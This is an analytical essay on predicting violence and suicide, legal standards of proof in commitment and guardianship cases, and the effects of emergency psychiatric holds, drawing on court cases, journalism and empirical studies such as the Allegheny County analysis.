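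American courts continued to rely on clinical opinion, and in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it in a death penalty case. Thomas Barefoot had murdered a police officer in Texas. To sentence him to death, the jury had to find that he would probably commit further violence. His four earlier convictions were for drug offenses and unlawful possession of firearms. Two psychiatrists who had not examined him answered a hypothetical question that summarized his history. One of them, James Grigson, testified that there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance that such a man would be violent again, and the jury sentenced Barefoot to death after deliberating for an hour.

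The American Psychiatric Association told the court that psychiatrists are wrong in about two out of three predictions of long-term violence. The majority did not seriously dispute this. They replied that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that cross-examination and opposing experts would let a jury sort good predictions from bad. Citing the Donaldson and Addington cases, they added that if this testimony was too unreliable for a sentencing hearing, it would also be hard to defend in a commitment hearing.

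In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that jurors give scientific evidence more weight than it deserves, and that a layman with the right statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist. He thought psychiatrists overpredict violence partly because they fear being responsible for a mistaken release. The facts of the case supported his argument, since Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at the trial and the jury heard only from doctors who were sure of their predictions. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the most widely criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history.

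Later research was somewhat more favorable to clinicians. In a 1993 study, Charles Lidz and colleagues followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months and asked both the patients and people who knew them about violence, instead of relying on arrests. Of the patients clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of a matched group about whom the clinicians had not been concerned. The clinicians' predictions were only slightly better than chance overall, and no better than chance for women.

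The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which recruited patients from acute psychiatric wards in three American cities in the 1990s, used the same kind of interviews on a larger scale. Of 951 discharged patients, 262 (27.5%) committed at least one violent act over an average of 41 weeks. This base rate is far higher than one in 1,000, but the researchers counted any assault that caused an injury and any threat with a weapon. Very few of the acts were killings.

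John Monahan, Steadman and others on the MacArthur team used the data to write software that sorts patients into risk groups. They expected 1% of the lowest-risk group and 64% of the highest to be violent. When they tested the software on new patients in 2005, the figures were 9% and 35%. The software did separate the groups, but about two-thirds of its high-risk patients were not violent during the follow-up, roughly the error rate the psychiatric association had given for its own members' predictions.

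Seena Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples in 2012, covering almost 25,000 people, many of them offenders. Of those whom violence risk tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% were later violent, compared with 9% of those rated low. A low rating is therefore much more reliable than a moderate or high one. Mossman, a forensic psychiatrist, pointed out in 2000 that an instrument can be reasonably accurate and still be of little practical use to a doctor who has to decide about a violent patient. A score that raises a patient's estimated risk from 15% to 35% is informative, but the doctor must still decide whether 35% is enough to hold him.

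### Suicide

Suicide is rarer than violence. Even among people who have just left a psychiatric hospital, about one in 200 dies by suicide within a year. Clinicians have used suicide risk scales for half a century with poor results, and since about 2015 many researchers have tried to do better by training machine-learning models on millions of medical records.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of such models. In studies that followed whole groups of patients forward in time, the models flagged 45% of the patients who died by suicide and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. At the yearly base rate of 0.7% in these groups, 70 of every 10,000 patients would die by suicide in a year. A model would flag about 32 of them and miss 38, while also flagging nearly 500 patients who would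 not die by suicide. Only 6% of flagged patients would therefore die by suicide, a figure known as the positive predictive value. It was 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment, which is more common.

Some published studies report much better numbers, often because of their design. A case-control study compares people who harmed themselves with people who did not, sometimes in equal numbers. This creates an artificial base rate of up to 50%, which makes any test look better. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model would perform at realistic rates. A model that matched the better results in their review would have a likelihood ratio of about 10, and one twice as good would have a ratio of 20.

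| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Predictive value at a ratio of 10 | Predictive value at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 58% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 79% |

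The last rows cover a whole year, so they are less useful than they look to a doctor deciding whether to hold a patient tonight. That doctor needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks. In the first four weeks after someone leaves a psychiatric hospital, the risk of self-harm is about 2.1%. At that rate, only 30% of the patients flagged by even the better model would harm themselves in that period.

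Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the old scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. In a more hopeful review published a month later, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) examined 167 models, including ones built with ordinary statistics. Their main measure was the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later self-harms or dies by suicide than to one who does not. In tests on other data sets, the median was 0.81, about as good as models that doctors already use for heart disease. Seyedsalehi and colleagues therefore say that blanket criticism of suicide prediction is not based on evidence. They add that the alternative to a model is usually a clinician's unaided judgment, which may be worse.

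The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest. A model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because predictive value, unlike ranking, depends on the base rate. Seyedsalehi and colleagues care most about *calibration*, which means that about 3% of the people given a 3% risk should have the outcome. Few developers had checked this. Many had trained their models on data with an artificially increased share of suicides, which makes the predicted risks far too high unless they are corrected. Only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on outside data, and the reviewers found five that performed well.

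One of the five, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. In one of its outside tests, only 1.3% of patients had a predicted risk above 5%. A well-calibrated model will therefore almost always put a patient's chance of dying by suicide within the year below 50%, even when the patient is at much higher risk than most people. Such an estimate may help a clinician plan care, but it is a weak basis for detaining anyone.

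The same arithmetic applies to newer work. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors*, a 2026 study of young people in a Brazilian emergency setting, reports a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76% for suicide attempts, with a positive predictive value of 34%. By Bayes' rule, those figures imply that roughly 15% of the young people in the test data had made an attempt. If the rate were 2%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct for about 6% of the people it flagged.

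### Why the errors stay hidden

Suppose a hospital detains 100 patients as dangerous, and 30 of them would otherwise have attacked someone. If the ward is secure, nobody gets hurt, and the hospital's records would look the same if the number had been 90 or three. A patient who behaves well on the ward can't prove that he would have behaved well at home, and his doctors may take his calm as a sign that the treatment is working.

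If a doctor releases a man who then kills someone, there will be an inquiry and newspapers will print the doctor's name, but a doctor who holds a harmless man for an extra year will probably never learn of the mistake. Livermore and colleagues thought that psychiatrists and judges naturally protect themselves by keeping patients until any possibility of danger has passed. Steadman drew a similar conclusion from New York, but added that the public and legislators want and even demand this caution.

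The data used to build prediction tools also contain hidden errors. If hospitals detain the patients who seem most dangerous, and detention prevents some of the violence, those patients will look safer in the records than they were. If researchers leave those patients out, the data cover only people already judged safe enough to release. Either way, a larger data set does not solve the problem.

Researchers can test predictions of danger when something other than the prediction decides who is released. Court orders made this possible in the Baxstrom and Dixon cases. Sometimes a judge releases patients against a hospital's advice. Livermore and colleagues cite testimony that such patients had done about as well as those the hospital had chosen to release. Harry Kozol and colleagues found otherwise in Massachusetts in 1972. Of 49 offenders released against their team's advice, 35% committed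 a serious assault within about five years, compared with 8% of the 386 the team had recommended for release. The team's judgments clearly had some predictive value, yet about two-thirds of the men it wanted to keep were not known to have seriously assaulted anyone.

### Degrees of risk and lighter interventions

Defenders of prediction object to counting those men as errors. They argue that if a doctor gives each patient a 35% chance of being violent, and 35 of every 100 such patients are, then the estimate was right for all of them, including those who were not violent. Quarantine also confines people because of a risk, and many of them turn out not to be infected. On this view, the forecast can be sound, and the dispute is over how much risk justifies detention.

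This is a good reply, but it requires someone to decide how many harmless people may be detained to prevent one violent attack. If that number is k and detention always works, detention is justified for anyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + k). The younger Baxstrom patients with serious records had a risk of 31%. They would all be held if k were 3, which sets the threshold at 25%, but released if k were 2, which raises it to 33%. Holding everyone flagged in the 1968 example would require a k of about 53. Commitment statutes use phrases such as "substantial likelihood" and leave the threshold to the judge. How sure a court must be is a separate matter, since a judge could be quite certain that a man's risk is only 20%.

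Another reply is that the law cannot do without forecasts. Judges make them when setting bail, and parole boards make them when releasing prisoners. *Predictions of Dangerousness*, a law journal article, argues that pretending to exclude forecasts from the law is self-deception, and that it is better to admit to them, study them and try to make them more accurate. Livermore and colleagues would accept much of this, but they objected to using forecasts to lock up people with a mental illness and no one else. They wrote that researchers could already identify groups in which 50 to 80% of people would soon commit a crime, yet nobody proposed detaining those groups in advance.

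One answer is that the law can leave sane people free because it can hold them responsible afterwards, which it often cannot do with someone who is seriously ill. But many people with a mental illness are legally responsible for what they do, so the argument would cover only patients who are likely to commit a crime they could not be convicted of. Livermore and colleagues thought that such a crime would be even harder to predict than violence.

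The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens to the person. Being wrong about 50 people matters much less if it leads to 50 unnecessary phone calls than if it leads to 50 unnecessary hospital stays. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a program of contact and follow-up was worth its cost even if the test used to select patients caught only 17% of those at risk, with a specificity of 95%. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, needed a test that caught 36%. Existing models meet both conditions.

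Spittal and colleagues are still unpersuaded, because a test that identifies fewer than half of the people at risk leaves the rest without help that might have worked. They would rather assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer effective aftercare without sorting patients by risk first. That is convincing where there is enough care for everyone, but where care is scarce somebody has to choose who gets it, and a calibrated model may be a better basis for that choice than a tired clinician's judgment.

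The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a model in this way since 2017. Each month it flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, and a clinician reviews their care and contacts them. John McCarthy and colleagues reported in 2021 that flagged patients kept more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts than comparable patients, but found no difference in deaths.

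## Standards of proof and what happens at hearings

The Department of Veterans Affairs can phone a patient because a computer flagged him, without having to prove anything. Before a court can commit him, someone has to present evidence that meets the standard of proof, which is how sure the judge or jury must be. In law, this standard is one of the main protections for people facing commitment or guardianship, but many of them have had no lawyer, were absent from their hearing, or had a hearing that lasted a few minutes.

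### The three standards

The lowest standard is "preponderance of the evidence", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. A claim meets it if it is more likely true than not. Courts use this standard for ordinary lawsuits about money. The highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, applies in criminal trials. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Definitions* explains it as proof that would leave no "reasonable doubt" in the mind of a "reasonable person", which mostly restates the term. "Clear and convincing evidence" lies between the two. American courts use it, for instance, for some accusations of fraud, where a defendant could lose his reputation as well as his money.

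Under a higher standard, courts wrongly restrict fewer people but turn away more who needed protection.

### *Addington v. Texas*

Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals seven times for short periods and three times indefinitely. His mother petitioned for his commitment, and the trial lasted six days. Addington accepted that he had a mental illness and did not dispute the state's account of his threats and assaults, but he argued that none of this was a substantial basis for calling him probably dangerous. The judge told the jurors to decide on "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence. Addington wanted the criminal standard, and a Texas appeals court agreed with him. The state's supreme court then reinstated the commitment, holding that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and that the judge's stricter instruction could only have helped him.

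The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions in 1979, without dissent. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that the two sides in a dispute over money can fairly share the risk of a mistake, but a wrongful commitment harms the individual far more than a wrongful release harms the state. Everyone behaves oddly at times, and under a low standard a jury might commit someone because of a few strange episodes. Under its own law, Texas had no interest in confining people who were not mentally ill or who posed no danger.

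Burger gave several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard. Commitment is not punishment. Doctors, relatives and friends continue to watch over the patient, so there will be chances to correct a mistaken commitment. Release is also not plainly good for a person with a debilitating illness, who is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". Burger's main reason was the uncertainty of psychiatry. A criminal jury decides whether someone did a particular thing, but a commitment jury has to interpret the facts with the help of experts, whose diagnoses rest largely on "impressions". He doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. A jury held to that standard might have to turn away patients who badly needed care. The Constitution therefore requires at least clear and convincing evidence, and states may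 demand more.

The argument about correcting mistakes is hard to accept from a court that had decided Kenneth Donaldson's case only four years earlier. Psychiatric uncertainty can also support a higher standard of proof, because unreliable experts are a reason to be more careful about locking people up. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the court should have required the criminal standard and left the reliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures.

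About a dozen states, including Massachusetts, were already using the criminal standard when Burger wrote. *Process Analysis of Judges’ Commitment Decisions*, a later study of five Massachusetts judges, found that nearly all of 35 hearings ended in commitment. The sample is small, and hospitals may have brought only strong cases, but the standard could evidently be met.

Burger admitted that nobody had compared how juries apply all three standards, and that the choice among them might make little difference in a particular case. He thought the choice still mattered, partly because it shows how much a society values liberty.

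### Deriving a threshold

Burger's point about unequal injuries can be expressed as a number. John Kaplan, an American law professor, did this for criminal trials in 1968, and *The Uncertainty of Proof* gives the derivation. It applies to protective restrictions as follows.

Let p be the probability that the person needs restricting, C1 the harm from a wrongful restriction, and C2 the harm from a wrongful refusal to restrict.

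1. If the court restricts the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1.
2. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C2.
3. Restricting is the better choice only when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1.
4. Adding p × C1 to both sides gives p × (C1 + C2) > C1.
5. The court should therefore restrict only when p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

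If a court requires a probability of 75%, a figure that people often attach to clear and convincing evidence, then C1 is three times C2, and the court is treating a wrongful restriction as three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A preponderance standard treats the two errors as equally bad. Kaplan assumed that convicting an innocent person was ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, which gives a threshold of 91%. The threshold for detaining dangerous people, 1 / (1 + k), is the same formula with k equal to C2 divided by C1.

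Critics object that the formula counts only errors, although correct decisions also have good and bad consequences. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, gives an example in which a rightful conviction counts as a good. With the errors still valued at ten to one, the threshold falls from 91% to 83%. The formula still works if C1 and C2 measure differences. C2 is then the difference in value between wrongly refusing to restrict someone and rightly restricting him. In a hospital like Donaldson's, which offered only custody, even a justified commitment did the patient little good. That makes C2 smaller and raises the threshold, so a court should require stronger proof when the hospital has less to offer.

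It is much harder to agree on how bad each kind of error is. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* reports two pilot surveys in which most respondents would rather spend three days in a psychiatric hospital than be attacked by someone with a knife, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. Jellema describes a survey about physically restraining hospital patients. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. These ratios give the following thresholds.

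| Whose view | C1 compared with C2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Former patients, on restraints | 141 times as bad | 99% |
| Kaplan, on criminal convictions | 10 times as bad | 91% |
| A court that insists on 75% | 3 times as bad | 75% |
| A court that uses a preponderance | Equally bad | 50% |
| Psychiatrists, on restraints | One-seventh as bad | 12.5% |

Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus to measure. He suggests proposing some costs, seeing what threshold they produce, and revising them if it looks unreasonable. When he tries this on an imaginary two-year detention for repeat violent offenders, his first set of costs gives a threshold of about 10%. He thinks that is far too low, so he changes the costs and gets about 50%. This procedure exposes the assumptions to criticism, but because people can change the costs when they dislike the result, they will mostly end up with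 a threshold that fits what they already thought.

### Being certain of a small risk

A jury can be more or less sure that Addington has threatened his mother, but it can only forecast whether he will hurt her. In 1978 John Monahan and David Wexler pointed out that commitment laws separately specify how large the risk must be and how sure the court must be that it is that large. For example, some laws required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm.

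Suppose records and witnesses establish a man's age, diagnosis and history of assaults, and good research shows that 26% of men like him become violent within some months. A judge could be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that his risk is about 26%, but no standard of proof can settle whether that risk is enough to hold him. Burger's opinion in *Addington* cites Monahan and Wexler's article on another point, but their distinction weakens his argument about uncertainty. Proving that a man belongs to a group with a known risk is much easier than proving beyond doubt that he will be violent, which may be impossible.

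*Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003) asked 26 judges how likely violence had to be before they would order a short commitment. As a group, they chose the risk class with a 26% chance of violence. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 56%, according to Jellema. By the formula, a 26% threshold treats a wrongful refusal to commit as nearly three times as bad as a wrongful commitment, almost exactly the reverse of what a 75% threshold implies. A short stay harms a person less than an indefinite one, so a lower threshold is defensible. But a patient who hears that the evidence against him must be "clear and convincing" may not realize that it only has to show about a one in four risk of violence.

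The law professor Fredrick Vars proposed combining the two requirements by requiring a court to be 90% confident that the person's true risk is above 50%. He calculated that, because risk scores are imprecise, a court using one real instrument would need a score of at least 65% to be that confident. A stricter standard of proof would therefore protect from confinement some people whose estimated risk was only slightly above 50%.

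### Standards for guardianship

*Addington* concerned commitment, so states choose their own standard for guardianship. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Establishment of Guardianships*, the 1997 uniform act, a model law for states to adopt, requires clear and convincing evidence that the person is incapacitated and that nothing less restrictive would meet their needs. Most states now use that standard, but New Hampshire's is stricter. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Guardians and Conservators*, a judge must find beyond a reasonable doubt that the person is incapacitated, that no suitable alternative is available, and that guardianship is necessary and is the least restrictive form of intervention.

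In England, incapacity need only be proved on the balance of probabilities, but judges are supposed to make a single decision themselves where they can rather than appoint a "deputy", the English counterpart of a guardian. If they do appoint one, they are supposed to limit the scope and duration of the deputy's powers as far as practicable. The lower standard should therefore normally lead to a smaller loss of rights than an American plenary guardianship. England uses the same standard for psychiatric detention. In 2005 two patients argued that tribunals should apply a higher standard before keeping them detained, and the courts disagreed. The Court of Appeal remarked that the standard matters more for disputed facts than for judgments about whether detention is necessary.

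### The 1987 Associated Press investigation

*Guardianship* (Associated Press, 1987) describes a hearing that reporters watched in a Fort Lauderdale boarding home. It concerned Billie, a 74-year-old woman who wanted to go home. Her court-appointed lawyer had originally waived the hearing, telling the court that she was arrogant and, in his lay opinion, had Alzheimer's disease. The hearing took place only because one of her three examiners had found her competent. Billie talked brightly but could not name her bank or the last several presidents. After a few minutes, a lawyer acting as judge declared her incompetent and gave control of her life to a man she did not know.

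The Los Angeles Times' *Move Under Way to Reform Laws Covering Guardianship of Elderly* describes a yearlong Associated Press investigation in which 67 reporters and editors read more than 2,200 randomly selected guardianship files from every state and the District of Columbia, some dating back to 1980. The average ward was 79, and two-thirds were women. The investigation found that 44% of wards had no lawyer during the process and 49% were not at their hearings. A quarter of the files had no sign of a hearing, and 34% had no medical evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Analysis Yields Portrait of Elderly Wards* adds that judges approved 97% of the petitions. Attendance was recorded in 8% of the files; the rest presumably recorded an absence, had no record either way, or involved no hearing.

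Courts knew little about what happened after they appointed a guardian. Financial accounts were missing or incomplete in 48% of the files, which made theft easier to hide. Only 16% contained a report on the ward's condition, and 13% had no entries after the appointment. A third of the wards had moved during the guardianship, and 64% had been in a nursing home at some point.

State laws allowed much of this. "Advanced age" was a sufficient ground in 25 states, and judges gave it as the reason in 8% of cases. At least 11 states required no medical evidence beyond the petitioner's own claims, and only 28 required a lawyer for the person facing guardianship. Tod Porterfield, an 83-year-old farmer in Indiana, went into a nursing home because a petition said he had Alzheimer's disease, though no doctor had diagnosed it. The claim came from a social worker at a hospital that had treated him for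 stomach trouble. He eventually got the guardianship overturned.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that judges were wrong, because families rarely go to court over a relative who is coping well, and weak petitions may never reach a judge. The absence of lawyers, doctors and hearings is stronger evidence of wrong decisions, since without them a judge had little chance of noticing a bad petition.

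### Lawyers who agree with the petition

Having a lawyer helps only if the lawyer argues for the client. Dennis Koson, a forensic psychiatrist, reviewed 200 guardianship cases in the county where Billie lived. Court-appointed lawyers had told the judge 90% of the time that no hearing was necessary, and in 44% of cases the lawyer also sat on the committee that judged the client's competence. One woman's file noted that she was more coherent in the morning. Her lawyer visited at 7:20 in the evening, found her incoherent and waived the hearing. In the summer of 1987, a Florida appeals court ruled that every guardianship case must have a hearing.

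Some judges wanted lawyers to behave this way because they thought a lawyer should support guardianship if the client plainly needed it. Someone with severe dementia may also be unable to give instructions. But a lawyer who privately decides that a client needs a guardian has answered the question the judge is supposed to decide, usually after a short conversation and without hearing any witnesses.

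*The Guardianship Puzzle*, by O'Sullivan and Hoffmann, found the same problem in Maryland. The state had rewritten its law in 1977 to give people facing guardianship a lawyer and the right to attend the hearing and have a jury. O'Sullivan, Hoffmann and their students read all 214 adult guardianship files from four places in the second half of 1992.

| | Associated Press, national | O'Sullivan and Hoffmann, Maryland |
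|---|---|---|
| Person had a lawyer | 56% | Nearly all |
| Medical opinion on file | 66% | 97% had two doctors' certificates |
| Hearing held | About 75% | 78% |
| Person attended | Recorded in 8% of files | A few; none testified |
| Petition granted | 97% | 95% |

Although nearly every case had a lawyer and the medical paperwork was much better, judges still granted almost everything petitioners asked for. In 46% of cases, the court had ordered the lawyer both to represent the person and to report to the judge. Of the lawyers who filed reports, 80% conceded that the client was disabled or needed a guardian, and fewer than half reported the client's views. In one case, the court appointed a woman's son as guardian even though the lawyer's report said she did not want him because he ignored her requests, such as buying her stockings and leaving her money for snacks. More than a quarter of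 the cases were contested, but none had a jury.

Hospitals filed 46% of the petitions in Baltimore, often because they could not discharge a patient until someone had authority to agree to a nursing home placement. The city's court had a fast procedure for these cases, which helped hospitals stop paying for beds but left little time to look for alternatives.

O'Sullivan and Hoffmann also report a 1994 national study of 726 cases in ten states. Most hearings took 15 minutes or less, and a quarter took under five. The person was absent from at least two-thirds of them. Hearings averaged 37 minutes when the person attended, though people may have been more likely to attend when there was something to dispute. Those who attended also told judges things their lawyers left out. A quarter of them objected to the guardianship or to being helped, while only 10% of lawyers raised such objections.

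Commitment hearings could be just as short. Two months after *Addington*, in a case about parents committing their children, Burger cited studies in which hearings averaged between about four and 13 minutes. He wrote that the protections of an adversary hearing might be "more illusory than real", and left the decision to doctors. Critics of short hearings argue instead that courts should make them longer and lawyers should question the experts properly.

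### What has improved

The Associated Press series led to reforms fairly quickly. A congressional report, *Abuses in Guardianship of the Elderly and Infirm* (1987), called the system a national disgrace, and in 1988 experts met at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin to draft recommendations. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Basics* calls this period the Wingspread era. Many states then rewrote their laws to define incapacity by what a person can do and strengthen rights to notice, counsel and a hearing. Maryland removed "senility or other mental weakness" from its list of grounds in 1991.

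A newer uniform act, from 2017, prohibits holding a hearing without the person unless there is clear and convincing evidence either that she has repeatedly refused to attend after a full explanation or that there is no practicable way for her to attend. Only a few states have adopted it. Most court systems could not report how often people now attend their hearings, because their case records contain little beyond dates.

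## Emergency psychiatric holds and what they do

A commitment hearing may last only a few minutes, but many people in psychiatric detention never have one. An emergency hold begins before any court is involved, often on a single doctor's decision, and the hospital may release the person before a judge learns of the case.

### How a hold begins and how it grows

*A Danger to Self and Others* sets out the procedure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh:

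1. A relative, neighbor or caseworker calls a public hotline and describes what the person said or did. Police officers and doctors can skip this step.
2. A county official decides whether the report justifies an examination. Officials approve 84% of calls.
3. Police bring the person to an emergency department, where a physician has to carry out the examination within two hours. The physician doesn't need to be a psychiatrist.
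4. If the physician finds that a mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days.
5. If the doctors on the psychiatric ward want more time, they petition the county court. The hearing usually takes place a little over three days after the examination, and the court can add up to 20 days.
6. Later petitions can extend the stay by 90 or 180 days.

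Between June 2014 and the end of 2023, physicians held 78% of the 16,630 people in the study, all of whom were having their first examination. Hospitals asked the court for more time in about half of those cases, and no court considered the rest. The court granted 73% of the requests.

California and England divide the decisions differently.

| | Pennsylvania | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
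| Who can start a hold | Police, doctors, or anyone whose report an official approves | Police and clinicians chosen by the county | Police, except in a private home, where they need a magistrate's warrant |
| Length of the first hold | 5 days | 72 hours | 24 hours, or 36 if a doctor extends it |
| Next stage | Up to 20 days, by court order | 14 days, on the signatures of two clinicians | 28 days, on the application of a mental health professional backed by two doctors |
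| First outside review | A court hearing, if the hospital wants more than 5 days | A hearing officer, within about a week of the first detention | A tribunal, if the patient applies |

After the 14 days, a California hospital can keep a suicidal patient for another 14 days and a gravely disabled patient for another 30, or longer under a conservatorship. Detaining someone for 180 days as a danger to others requires a court order. In England, patients can be detained for treatment after the first 28 days. This detention can last up to six months at first, and again no judge has to approve it beforehand. The Mental Health Act 2025 shortens some of the English periods, but ministers are introducing it gradually.

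By Widra's figures, California has about one 14-day detention for every two 72-hour holds. The study of Allegheny County estimates that the United States has 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year, or 357 per 100,000 people. In an interview with Aftab, *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, Welle, who co-wrote the study, compares this with rates of 307 in Allegheny County, over 900 in Florida, and 8 in Trieste, an Italian city known for community care. England had about 90 new detentions per 100,000 people in 2024-25, excluding police detentions that did not lead to further detention.

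### Pressures towards detention

Welle asked a doctor how often he felt certain of his decision after one of these examinations, and the doctor said "rarely". When a doctor is unsure, several things make it easier to hold the patient than to release them.

One reason doctors order holds is the fear of blame that Livermore and colleagues described. Awais Aftab, the psychiatrist who interviewed Welle, writes in *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* that the real purpose of many holds is to protect the doctor and the hospital from lawsuits and complaints. Nobody holds the doctor liable if a detained patient loses a job or an apartment, or dies three months later. Pittsburgh doctors have had a local reason to worry since March 2012, when a man with a mental illness opened fire at the city's Western Psychiatric Hospital. Two people died and seven were hurt. The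 gunman had been hospitalized involuntarily before, and medical staff had been considering another examination. Hospital administrators told the researchers that doctors also face pressure from exhausted caregivers and people who fear for their own safety.

Doctors also often have little else to offer. A team in Allegheny County visits people with severe mental illness three to five times a week, but it serves only about 500 people and took on about 25 new ones in 2024. In Washington State, a task force found that services before, during and after commitment were short of resources and out of reach for too many people, according to KIRO 7's *‘Needs to be improved’* (2026).

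Shortages also leave people waiting in emergency departments after a doctor has decided to hold them. Pierce County, Washington, used to keep such patients in ordinary hospitals when certified psychiatric facilities were full. Ten of them challenged this, and in 2014 the state's supreme court ruled that a lack of beds did not make the practice lawful. Scarce beds can also lead doctors to use a hold to get a willing patient admitted. An emergency department worker, commenting anonymously on a critique of the Allegheny study, wrote that the psychiatric unit at their hospital took only patients who had private insurance or were under an involuntary hold. Doctors there sometimes told patients who wanted care what they would need to say to qualify for a hold. This is one person's account, but such holds would appear in the statistics as coercion even though the patients wanted a bed.

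Hospitals can also earn money by keeping beds full. A typical stay in Allegheny County lasts 12.5 days and costs about $670 a day. In 2020 Universal Health Services, one of the largest American operators of psychiatric hospitals, agreed to pay $117 million to settle government claims that its hospitals had admitted patients who did not need inpatient care and kept others too long. Acadia Healthcare, another chain, settled similar claims for $19.85 million in September 2024, the same month the New York Times reported that its hospitals had held people without medical need to collect insurance payments. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Daily payment probably influences how long a hospital keeps someone more than it influences the initial decision to hold them. In Pennsylvania the ward's doctors, not the emergency physician, decide whether to ask for more time.

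### The Allegheny County study

Doctors try to hold the patients who are most at risk, so it is hard to tell whether holds prevent harm. If those patients do badly afterwards, either their illness or the hold could be the reason. A randomized trial would solve this, but no ethics board would let researchers detain people at random. Welle, who is chief data scientist at the county's human services department, and the economists Natalia Emanuel and Valentin Bolotnyy found something close to such a trial in Pittsburgh's emergency departments.

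The next free doctor normally examines each arriving patient, and doctors differ so much that who is free can decide whether the patient goes home. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hold 64% of the people they examine, and those near the strict end hold 93%. At the extremes, one doctor held 11%, while 46 held everyone.

Suppose a lenient and a strict doctor work the same shift and see similar patients. Of every 1,000 patients, the lenient doctor holds 640 and the strict one holds 930, so only the strict doctor would hold the 290 who make up the difference. If the strict doctor's 1,000 patients later have three more deaths, the extra deaths must come from those 290, since everyone else would get the same decision from either doctor. Three extra deaths among 290 patients is an increase in the risk of death of about one percentage point.

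Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the doctor's tendency to hold other patients, which affects whether this patient is held but should have no other connection with the patient's outcome. The researchers applied the method to 424 doctors in 14 hospitals, comparing only patients who came to the same hospital on the same kind of shift. They excluded people under 18 or over 64, repeat patients, and anyone admitted voluntarily, because in those cases the choice of doctor or the decision was less likely to depend on chance. They then linked the examinations to court records and medical examiners' reports.

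In the full data, moving a patient from a doctor who never holds anyone to one who always does would raise the patient's chance of being charged with a violent crime within three months by 2.1 percentage points. It would raise the chance of being held by 83 points rather than 100, because a doctor's record predicts the next decision imperfectly. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the effect of a hold, which is about 2.6 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The same calculation for deaths gives 1.0 point. The table shows how both effects changed over time.

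| Time since the examination | Increase in violent crime charges | Increase in deaths by suicide or overdose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3% | 1.0 point, from a base of 1.1% |
| 6 months | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 12 months | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

For every 1,000 people held in doubtful cases, about 26 more faced a violent crime charge within three months and 10 more died by suicide or overdose. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 4 to 48 per 1,000 for charges and 2 to 18 per 1,000 for deaths.

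The latest full version of the paper is the July 2025 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank's October 2025 post of the same name, *A Danger to Self and Others*, repeats its three-month estimates, and Emanuel listed the paper that November as submitted to the *American Economic Review*. Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025) reproduces a different version of the abstract, which says that holds "more than double" the risk of death by suicide or overdose, while the staff report says they "nearly double" it. It isn't clear which version was written first.

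I would put little weight on the word "double" in either version.

The 1.1% baseline is an estimate of what would have happened to these patients without a hold, and such estimates can be far off. For deaths from natural causes, the same method gives a negative baseline at five and six months, which is impossible. The increase in percentage points is more reliable than the ratio.

### Which patients the estimate covers

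The result applies only to people whom some doctors would hold and others would release. The researchers call these people "judgment calls" and estimate that they make up 43% of those examined. Each patient saw only one examining doctor, so nobody can identify individual judgment calls, but the researchers can describe the group statistically. Compared with everyone examined, its members were more likely to have earlier criminal charges and emergency visits, and less likely to have a diagnosis of serious mental illness.

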